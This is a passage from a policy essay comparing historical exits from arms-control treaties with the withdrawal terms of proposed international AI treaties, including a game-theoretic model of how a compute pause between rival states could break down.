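| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
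|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, banned work on new capital ships from 1931 to 1936.

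The ratio allowed Japan three tons for every five American tons, which was generous for the size of its economy. According to an encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan's economy was only 18% as large as America's at the start of the 1922 negotiations, and Japan would have struggled in an unrestricted race. But the leaders of Japan's navy resented the limits and wanted to build more ships, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* points out.

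Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the 1922 treaty on 31 December 1936, the earliest possible date. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government objected to the ratio system and had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had refused. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

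The treaty gave the other powers two years to prepare a response and required all parties to confer within a year of any notice. They met in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out the following month. The United States, Britain and France then signed a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced the maximum gun size to 14 inches, with an exception if other powers stayed out. The new treaty had little effect without Japan and Italy.

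### What Japan built

Japan's assurance about aggrandisement was false. According to *Les cuirassés de la classe “Yamato”*, from the French magazine *Navires et Histoire*, the naval staff had secretly decided in August 1934, four months before Japan gave notice, to draw up plans for four very powerful battleships. The first, the *Yamato*, weighed about 72,000 tons fully loaded and far exceeded the old limit however its weight is measured.

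Japan kept some of the details secret, but not the general intention. It called the ship's 18.1-inch guns "special type 40 cm", which suggested about 16 inches, and American analysts did not work out the true size until February 1944, according to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons. But the press had reported in February 1936 that Japan planned to build the world's largest battleship once the treaty ended. British officials doubted that Japan could afford one, according to Papers Past's *Secret Building*, a newspaper report from the time.

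Large ships take years to build. Japan began the *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after the treaties ended, and it entered service in December 1941, a few days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan's rivals started sooner: Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and the United States began one that October. Japan's exit removed the limits on the size of each ship and each navy, but most of this work would have been possible without it, because the ban on new capital ships would have ended at the end of 1936 anyway and the 1922 treaty would have allowed replacements for old ones.

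Those limits mattered most for aircraft carriers. After the treaties had ended, Japan began building two of the six carriers that later attacked Pearl Harbor. Under its 81,000-ton treaty limit for carriers, Japan would have had to scrap older ones to make room for these two.

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who saw the failed London conference as the start of a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor. Few people at the time expected such consequences. According to the article, American and British leaders were confident that they could win a race, and one American newspaper welcomed one.

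### Two exits without an immediate surge

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that a country with a good shield might be tempted to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm it. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. According to Finke, Bush argued that the treaty stopped the United States from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

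Russia objected, but during the notice period the two countries signed another treaty to reduce their deployed long-range warheads. The United States placed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 by 2017, far too few to stop a full Russian attack.

The longer-run effects are much more disputed. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a manoeuvrable warhead, and said Russia had developed them in response to the American exit. If he was telling the truth, the exit started a race that took 16 years to become visible. But his explanation also conveniently blamed Washington. Russia had other reasons to modernise, and Soviet engineers had worked on manoeuvrable warheads in the 1980s, when the treaty was still in force.

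New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two countries renewed the treaty once, in 2021, so they knew five years ahead that it would expire in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and accused the United States of breaking the treaty. When the treaty expired, the limit on warheads ended, but neither side lost much information because they were already sharing little.

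No surge like that of 1961 followed immediately, but ten months is too short to judge the effect because new missiles and submarines take years to build. Both countries also have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, and without inspections other governments might be slow to notice.

| Limit | Notice | Hidden preparation | Speed of build-up | New agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
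| Nuclear test halt, ended 1961 | Two days | Months of work at test sites, and design work since 1958 | 59 Soviet tests in four months | Partial test ban in 1963 |
| Naval treaties, ended 1936 | Two years | Secret battleship plans from August 1934 | New British ships at once; *Yamato* begun after ten months and in service after five years | London treaty of 1936, without Japan and Italy |
| ABM Treaty, ended 2002 | Six months | None needed, since the US stated its plans | First interceptors in 2004, 44 by 2017 | Treaty on warheads in 2002, but none on missile defence |
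| New START, ended 2026 | Five years, from its last renewal | None publicly known | No immediate surge | None in place at expiry |

### Did the end of the limit cause the build-up?

Worsening relations might have caused both the end of a limit and the arms build-up that followed. In the formula, R(after) − R(kept) excludes any build-up that hostility would have produced anyway. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control usually reflects a state's existing willingness to limit its weapons rather than creating it. On this view, the 1922 treaty worked because all three leading naval powers already wanted to spend less, and failed when Japan no longer did.

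The sequence of events in the 1930s partly supports him. Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931, long before it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. A U.S. State Department telegram from around the time of the notice pointed out that Japan had a legal right to leave, and that its illegal act had been to violate the Nine-Power Treaty, which protected China.

Relations were also poor in 1961, when the Soviet Union was trying to force the Western powers to change the status of West Berlin. Wellerstein thinks the Berlin crisis was the real cause of the new tests. The American intelligence estimate gave more weight to technical motives. Soviet designers had gone almost three years without a test, and wanted to try out missile defences, lighter warheads and bombs that used less nuclear material. The estimate concluded that these needs had been growing for some time and that the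 Berlin crisis then gave the Soviet Union a political reason to act. If that is right, the halt itself had created some of the pressure to resume testing.

But hostility did not produce a surge while the limits were in force. Japan did not begin a new battleship for more than five years after it invaded Manchuria. The test halt survived the spy-plane crisis of May 1960 and more than a year of fruitless talks. Limits that held through such periods must have had some effect of their own, if only because neither side wanted to be blamed for breaking them. According to the intelligence estimate, Soviet leaders had spent the spring of 1961 hoping the United States would test first.

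The other side's reaction is better evidence that ending a limit causes harm. Kennedy had resisted pressure from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories to resume testing, and he justified his atmospheric tests by pointing to the Soviet ones. Without the Soviet tests, the United States would probably not have carried out 96 tests in 1962.

The two later cases suggest that neither hostility nor the end of a limit is enough to cause an immediate surge. Relations between the United States and Russia were fairly good when the ABM Treaty ended and very bad when New START ended, and neither country rushed to build either time. The United States had no effective missile shield ready in 2002, whereas the Soviet Union had prepared test sites and a backlog of designs in 1961.

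The current halt to nuclear testing supports the same conclusion. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the 1996 treaty that would ban all tests has never taken effect. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but had not resumed testing by October 2025. The two countries have carried out more than 1,700 tests between them, so they probably have much less to learn from another test than they did in 1961.

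## Draft treaties to limit AI, and how a state could leave them

Japan left the naval treaties and the United States left the ABM Treaty under the treaties' own withdrawal clauses. The negotiators of a treaty limiting AI would also have to decide how a state could leave. Two of the proposals researchers have made for such a treaty deal with withdrawal in detail. One would make leaving slow and impose severe consequences on the state that left, while the other would let a state leave in four months.

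### The default rules of exit

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Articles 54, 56 and 62 matter most for a government that wants to leave a treaty.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if every other party consents. If an AI treaty required a year's notice, a state could give that notice and wait, or leave sooner with everyone's agreement. The legal scholar Helfer points out in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that ignores the exit terms remains a party and may be in breach if it stops complying.

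Under Article 56, a state can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that is allowed to leave must give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave it. The UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. North Korea seems to have given in, since it submitted an overdue report under the covenant in 2000.

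How Article 56 would apply to AI is uncertain. During the drafting of the convention, Humphrey Waldock proposed a list of treaties, including disarmament treaties, that should continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause. The final text left out his list. A state that wanted to hold others to an AI limit could cite his reasoning, but the departing state could answer that governments never adopted it.

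Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. For example, if a treaty required inspections of specialised AI chips and someone then discovered how to train frontier models on home computers, the duty to inspect a few hundred data centres would become a duty to inspect every household.

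Finke suggests another case, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members. That would give members a good political reason to leave but a doubtful legal one. Negotiators who had read Finke could hardly call the change unforeseen, and the members' duty to stay below a limit on compute would be the same as before, though more burdensome.

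Leaving a treaty doesn't cancel a state's responsibility for earlier violations, and all of its duties continue during the notice period. Helfer also notes that a state can revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, so the notice period gives the other parties time to persuade it to stay.

### Can a US president leave a treaty alone?

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't specify who may end one. In December 1978, President Jimmy Carter announced he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. A year later, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of *Goldwater v. Carter* without deciding whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. Four justices considered the question a political one for the president and Congress to settle. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought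 the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter.

It is still legally unsettled whether a US president can leave a treaty without Congress's approval, but presidents have done so. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress, and a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by members of the House challenging the withdrawal. Trump also left the INF Treaty without a vote in Congress.

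Courts elsewhere have been stricter. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could give notice to leave the European Union, and a South African court blocked the government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. Even after a valid exit ends a treaty's obligations in international law, they may continue in domestic law. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict at the Interface of International and Domestic Law* (Helfer, 2019) treats this as an unresolved question.

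Congress could try to stop a president from withdrawing from an AI treaty alone. It passed such a law for NATO in 2023, which forbids a president to leave without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. A president might challenge a similar law on AI as an intrusion on executive power. Without such a law, the other parties would have to assume that a single American election could end US participation.

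### The 2025 draft makes leaving costly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the main threshold in Biden's order, and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train.

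The agreement would have no end date. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms-control treaties often use this wording, and they generally let the withdrawing state judge whether the condition is met.

The draft's requirements during those 12 months are much less common. The departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it could not develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it left. It would also have to hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every large group of AI chips. According to the commentary on the draft, these duties go beyond anything its authors readily found in earlier exit clauses.

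The departing state would also remain exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If a party had credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, that party could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The same rules would apply to members, former members and states that had never joined.

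Another clause would let the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement, limit annual chip production so that no state could build up a large stock before leaving. But the United States and China would be the Council's first members, and a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the Council's consensus. Unless the rules barred members from voting on their own inspections, either country could block an inspection of its sites during its notice year. The other would then have to rely on routine monitoring and its own spies.

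### Finke's proposal makes leaving easier

Finke's less restrictive proposal instead assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a limit on training compute but can't switch off each other's chips, and that a state outside the agreement might catch up. Finke also focuses more on how the limit should end if it succeeds. None of the eight existing treaties or groups of treaties Finke examined set conditions for ending it entirely because it had achieved its purpose.

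Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition should be satisfied only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies with money at stake are trying to satisfy its wording.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out, since it might otherwise cheat.
- **Verifiability:** the parties should be able to agree on whether the condition holds.
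- **Precedent:** governments are more likely to trust an arrangement that has worked before.

That is also Finke's order of importance. None of the options scores highly on all four:

| Condition for relaxing or leaving the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
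| Progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

If a treaty's limits are relaxed on a set date, everyone can check when that date arrives, but AI may be no safer by then. Progress in safety is a much better guide to when to relax them, but it is much harder to measure. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relaxed a treaty because of the first result would have acted too soon.

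Finke therefore recommends a limit that applies immediately and lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and was followed two years later by binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would set the limit first and settle the conditions for relaxing it later.

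### Where the four months come from

A party to Finke's agreement could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a lagging state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke sets the notice period at four months. (The fastest planned construction of a much larger, gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months.)

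The calculation assumes that members can't prevent or predict the outsider's progress and that construction doesn't get faster. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

This derivation considers only what the departing state needs. A notice period also protects the states that stay, which would need time to find out why a member was leaving, negotiate with it and prepare a response. Four months is very short for that, especially if the departing state has the most advanced AI. An escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend a duty without leaving, might suit Finke's scenario better. The members could raise the limit while the outsider was a threat and keep their inspectors in place.

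Here are the two sets of terms side by side:

| | 2025 draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Changes to the main terms | Consensus of the Executive Council | Agreement of the parties, on conditions that a new body proposes |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
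| Special duties before leaving | Hand over or disable AI chips and chip-making equipment | None |
| Consequences after leaving | Exposure to sanctions, sabotage and force | Mainly damage to reputation |

The difference in duration may matter as much as the difference in notice. A hostile government would have to withdraw from a treaty with no end date to stop being part of it. Under Finke's terms, a hostile government in power in the fifth year could end the limit for everyone by refusing to agree on new conditions or an extension.

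### The dilemma

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that isn't sure how a treaty will turn out is more likely to join, and may accept deeper commitments, if it can leave. It may also leave openly instead of staying and secretly breaking the rules. But when leaving is easy, a state can abandon the treaty as soon as compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, have less reason to invest in complying.

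The formal model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) supports a compromise in which states cooperate less deeply at the start because one of them might leave, but always accept some chance of exit.

Existing treaties usually give states some way out. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements and found that 60% had an exit clause, though fewer than half of the security agreements did, as Helfer reports. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found exit clauses in 70% of its sample. Only 13 agreements in that sample, or about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no time limit.

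States rarely withdraw from treaties, even when leaving is easy. According to a count Helfer cites, members had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered between 1945 and 2004. This pattern may not hold for a limit on frontier AI, which would impose much heavier obligations than many of those treaties do.

Koremenos and Nau also found that agreements their members had strong incentives to break tended to have longer notice periods. A limit on AI would create such incentives, because a state that broke it could gain a large lead over those that complied. The most common notice periods are 12 and six months, so the 2025 draft's notice period is ordinary and Finke's is rather short.

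A long notice period may not discourage states from joining. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger studied 619 environmental agreements in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (2020) and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. Their explanation is that a long wait reassures each state that the others can't suddenly leave. They also point out that accepting 24 months' notice instead of 12 is a very small concession for a government. Giving up every large group of AI chips would be a far bigger one, so the study supports a 12-month notice period but not the 2025 draft's other terms.

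*Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024), a study of 2,536 investment treaties, found that capital-exporting democracies tended to secure longer commitments from less democratic partners and to keep more freedom for themselves with democratic ones. An American negotiator who applied this reasoning to AI would want to bind China for a long time, but the same clause would bind the United States, where a change of government is more likely to bring a change of policy.

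### A new government gives notice on its first day

The two sets of terms would work differently in practice. Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty, and a president who opposes it takes office on 20 January 2029 and gives notice of withdrawal that afternoon, citing a threat to the country's supreme interests.

Under Finke's terms, the United States would be free of the treaty by month 4, on 20 May. The treaty would have limited training but not construction, so an American company could have spent the four months building a data centre and could start a forbidden training run that day. The other members would still be bound, and if China had waited 30 days before giving its own notice, it would be bound until 19 June. Each party would have a reason to give notice as soon as another did, so the agreement could end within weeks of the first exit.

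Under the 2025 draft, the United States would still have eight months to go before it could leave. A training run above 10²⁴ operations would still be a violation, inspectors would be in American data centres, and companies should already be disabling chips or shipping them abroad. The president could still revoke the notice of withdrawal. Other governments could offer changes to the treaty, and American companies that faced losing their chips would probably lobby hard for a settlement.

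By month 12, on 20 January 2030, American developers would have had eight months of unrestricted training under Finke's terms. That is slightly longer than the best American models' lead over the best Chinese ones, which is seven months in figures Finke cites. Under the 2025 draft, the United States would be legally free to train but would have almost no hardware to train on. It might be able to rent monitored computing power from the remaining members. A new chip industry would take years to build, and other states could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was meant for developing superintelligence.

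Even 12 months is short compared with a president's four-year term. Leaving the Paris climate agreement took most of Trump's first term, because no state could give notice in the agreement's first three years and notice then took a year. He announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Huikuri and Shim calculate that the United States was out for just 107 days. The three-year wait had passed by the time Trump returned to office in 2025, so his second exit took only a year. A similar clause would best protect an AI treaty against a hostile government that took office soon after the treaty began.

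### Would a hostile government obey the exit terms?

The first US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement is evidence that a state leaving an AI treaty might follow the treaty's exit rules. Trump's first administration said it would follow the full withdrawal procedure and keep its commitments in the meantime. However, complying demanded little of the US, because the agreement set no penalties and let each country choose its own targets.

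Some governments, including the United States, have left treaties with little or no notice. In 2005 the United States left an agreement that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights, apparently with immediate effect. The agreement had no exit clause, and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would have required a year's notice.

North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. Many states still don't recognise its exit, but it tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite the UN sanctions that followed.

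The 2025 draft would give states a much stronger reason to disobey, because it would require a departing state to disable the chips it might be leaving in order to use. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. It could stay in the agreement and cheat, or announce its exit and exclude the inspectors. It would then be violating the treaty, which would give the other members legal grounds for complaint but no control over the chips. The United States and China could each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

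The duty to give up chips may still deter some governments from giving notice of withdrawal. A president who only disliked the inspections, or wanted slightly higher limits, would have a strong reason to negotiate rather than leave. The duty would be least likely to deter governments determined to build dangerous AI.

### Could enforcement cause a war?

Parties to the 2025 draft would promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation, but a state that had left might no longer consider itself bound by that promise. Some treaty duties do outlast exit. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Even if the AI treaty had a similar clause, a government would be unlikely to accept the bombing of its data centres because a predecessor had signed it.

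The legal case for an attack would also be weak. The UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties and recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft argues that states might have to act first because superintelligence would develop so fast and threaten so many people, but few governments would accept that argument from a rival that had attacked them.

Protective Actions are more credible against a small state than against the United States or China, the two countries whose exit would matter most. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and could start the kind of war that the treaty was partly meant to prevent. If other states were too afraid to do it, the threat would deter little.

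In the formula used earlier, strict exit terms lower p, the chance that a state abandons the limit, but may raise R(after), the risk if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that easy terms give a 40% chance of exit and that exit adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The possibility of exit then adds 1.2 points to the overall risk. If strict terms cut the chance of exit to 10%, but exit added 15 points because of the danger of war, the overall increase would be 1.5 points and the strict terms would be worse. If the danger of war were smaller and exit added only 8 points, the increase would be 0.8 points and the strict terms would be safer.

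The draft's supporters can reply that the comparison depends on how dangerous unrestricted development is. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and on that view preventing it may justify some risk of war. But a government leaving the treaty would probably think the danger much smaller, so it would see an attack on its data centres as plain aggression. War would be most likely if each side sincerely believed its own estimate.

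The commentary on the 2025 draft describes some ways to enforce the limit without bombs, although the draft doesn't include them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI chips. They could also make chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licences, or put important data centres in third countries. An expired licence is less likely to start a war than an air strike. But each country would be giving a rival control over chips that its hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces had come to depend on, and the rival might use that control in an unrelated dispute. The parties would also have to put these measures in place while they still trusted each other enough, because a government that planned to leave would have strong reason to refuse.

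## If an AI pause ended early: accumulated compute and a restarted race

The terms of an AI treaty affect how easily a state can leave, but the danger also depends on when it leaves. A limit on training does not stop factories from making chips, so if the limit ends after a few years, developers can immediately use all the chips made in the meantime. Researchers call this accumulated computing power a compute overhang. Similarly, when the nuclear test halt ended in 1961, Soviet scientists could test the designs they had prepared during it.

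*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two rival countries. In the model, each country has less time to respond to cheating as chips accumulate, and eventually the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the pause is worth to them. Gan assumed most of the model's inputs or took them from other people's guesses, so its dates illustrate how a pause could fail rather than predict when one would. The model also suggests that a pause that ends late could leave the world safer than one that ends early, because safety researchers would have had longer to work.

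### Plan A

Gan's main example of such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, unrestrained development would have produced superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. They reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when models match the top human experts, and restart it five years later.

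Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. The planners estimate that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips. They think a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

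The pause has an end date partly because the planners expect any such deal to collapse eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran nuclear deal and New START as precedents. Better chips and algorithms would also let developers train dangerous models on ever smaller computers, which are easier to hide.

But Plan A would let the world's stock of chips keep growing. It favors improving AI with more computing power over cleverer algorithms, partly because developers could then use large models that reason in readable text. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan by the research group Forethought, total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

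### The model

Gan's model covers the period between two milestones. At the first, AI fully automates software engineering, and at the second it surpasses human experts in virtually every field. Getting from one to the other takes 18 months at full speed. Four equations describe what happens:

| Quantity | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | K = K₀ × 2^(t/6) | Compute doubles every six months |
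| Capability | dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½ | Progress depends on how good the current model is at research and on the square root of the compute used for research |
| Safety knowledge | dS/dt = σ × y(s) | Knowledge grows faster when safety research gets a larger share of compute |
| Hazard | λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S) | Danger comes from having a capable model and from building a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both |

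Here t is the time in months, K₀ is the starting compute, and F is capability, which runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. The share of compute used for capability research is x, and the share used for safety research is s. A model's productivity as a researcher is φ(F), which rises tenfold between the milestones. The knowledge gained in a month of safety research at its normal share of compute is σ, and y(s) adjusts that gain for larger or smaller shares.

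The hazard, λ, is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Gan calls the h(F) part state hazard, which accumulates for as long as a model of that capability exists. The k(F) part, step hazard, arises only while developers are training a stronger model. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, if H is 1.39, the chance is 75%.

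If compute doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2⁴ = 16 in 24 months. The exponent of ½ in the capability equation is the research elasticity, which measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Since the square root of 16 is 4, a country that restarted after 24 months could do research four times as fast as when it stopped, with models no more capable than it had then.

### How the response window shrinks

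In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because it would have less to copy as it got closer and would have to rely on its own much slower research.

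If both countries pause, neither improves its models and the gap between them stays the same. But after 24 months, the follower could do its own research four times as fast, a change that a government watching only the gap would miss. Copying would be no faster, so the time the follower needs to catch up would fall by only about half, to 5.74 months. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to detect a breakout and restart its own programme.

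| Month of the pause | Compute, compared with the start | Research capacity | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 2× | 1.4× | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 4× | 2× | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 8× | 2.8× | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 16× | 4× | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column is the rate at which inspectors would have to detect cheating to deter it. Gan calculates this by giving each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Both countries are better off if both pause than if both race, but each is tempted to cheat because it gains most by racing while the other pauses.

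If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country gets only the race payoff of 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff for complying. If the window is shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same odds, which costs more.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, spending 1.5 on monitoring produces about 0.056 findings per month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9.

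Deterrence in this sense is fairly weak protection. It makes cheating not worthwhile on average, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success.

### What would make a pause last longer

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on how fast compute grows. In the example, the countries plan to pause for 36 months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
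|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

With monitoring at half the price, cooperation holds for as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the planned restart would come before a country that cheated could catch up. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries value it more and will pay more to keep it. Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect of the changes in the table, and it does not require either government to change its mind about AI.

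These dates rest on the assumption that a country loses something important when a rival overtakes its paused models. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would still reach the second milestone first, in month 39.6, after its scheduled restart. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The shrinking window is therefore most dangerous if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance if a government could use it to disable the other side's computers.

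### If one government stops believing in the danger

Gan keeps each government's view of the stakes fixed, but an election can change that view. The payoffs in the example assume a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Suppose a new government in one country puts each of these probabilities at half that level.

According to Gan's formulas, that government would gain only 1.05 by cooperating, and cheating would look more attractive. The monitoring it was willing to pay for could deter it from cheating only if the response window were almost 18 months long. The window is 12 months on the first day, so the pause could not last even before any chips had accumulated. In this example, a moderately sceptical government would end cooperation without being hostile to safety measures in general.

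Gan also tried two different levels of risk in the model. When full-speed development carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, cooperation lasted only until month 0.1, because neither country had much to gain from it. At 75%, a race was at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart was not credible. The threat became credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but cooperation then held only until month 10.4. A pause of this kind seems to require that governments fear a race, but not so much that they would never join one.

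### How Plan A differs from the example

Gan's 36-month pause begins at the first milestone, while Plan A's five-year pause would come at a much higher level of capability. Two other differences have opposite effects on how long cooperation might last.

Plan A would make the rivals more equal. Forethought puts the United States at 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China at 8%. By 2040, those shares would be 35% and 20%. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the pause would never start at the standard price of monitoring, but it could start at half that price.

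However, chips would accumulate more slowly during the pause than Gan assumes. Plan A's projections, as Forethought quotes them, imply that compute would grow roughly tenfold between 2035 and 2040, compared with about 1,000-fold at Gan's rate. In the main example, cooperation ends in month 18.9, once research capacity has tripled. At Plan A's rate, that tripling would take nearly five years, about as long as the planned pause. This rough comparison suggests that month 18.9 is too pessimistic for Plan A if the rivals remain unequal.

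### Would a late restart be more dangerous?

If either country withdrew openly, both could restart with all the chips they had accumulated.

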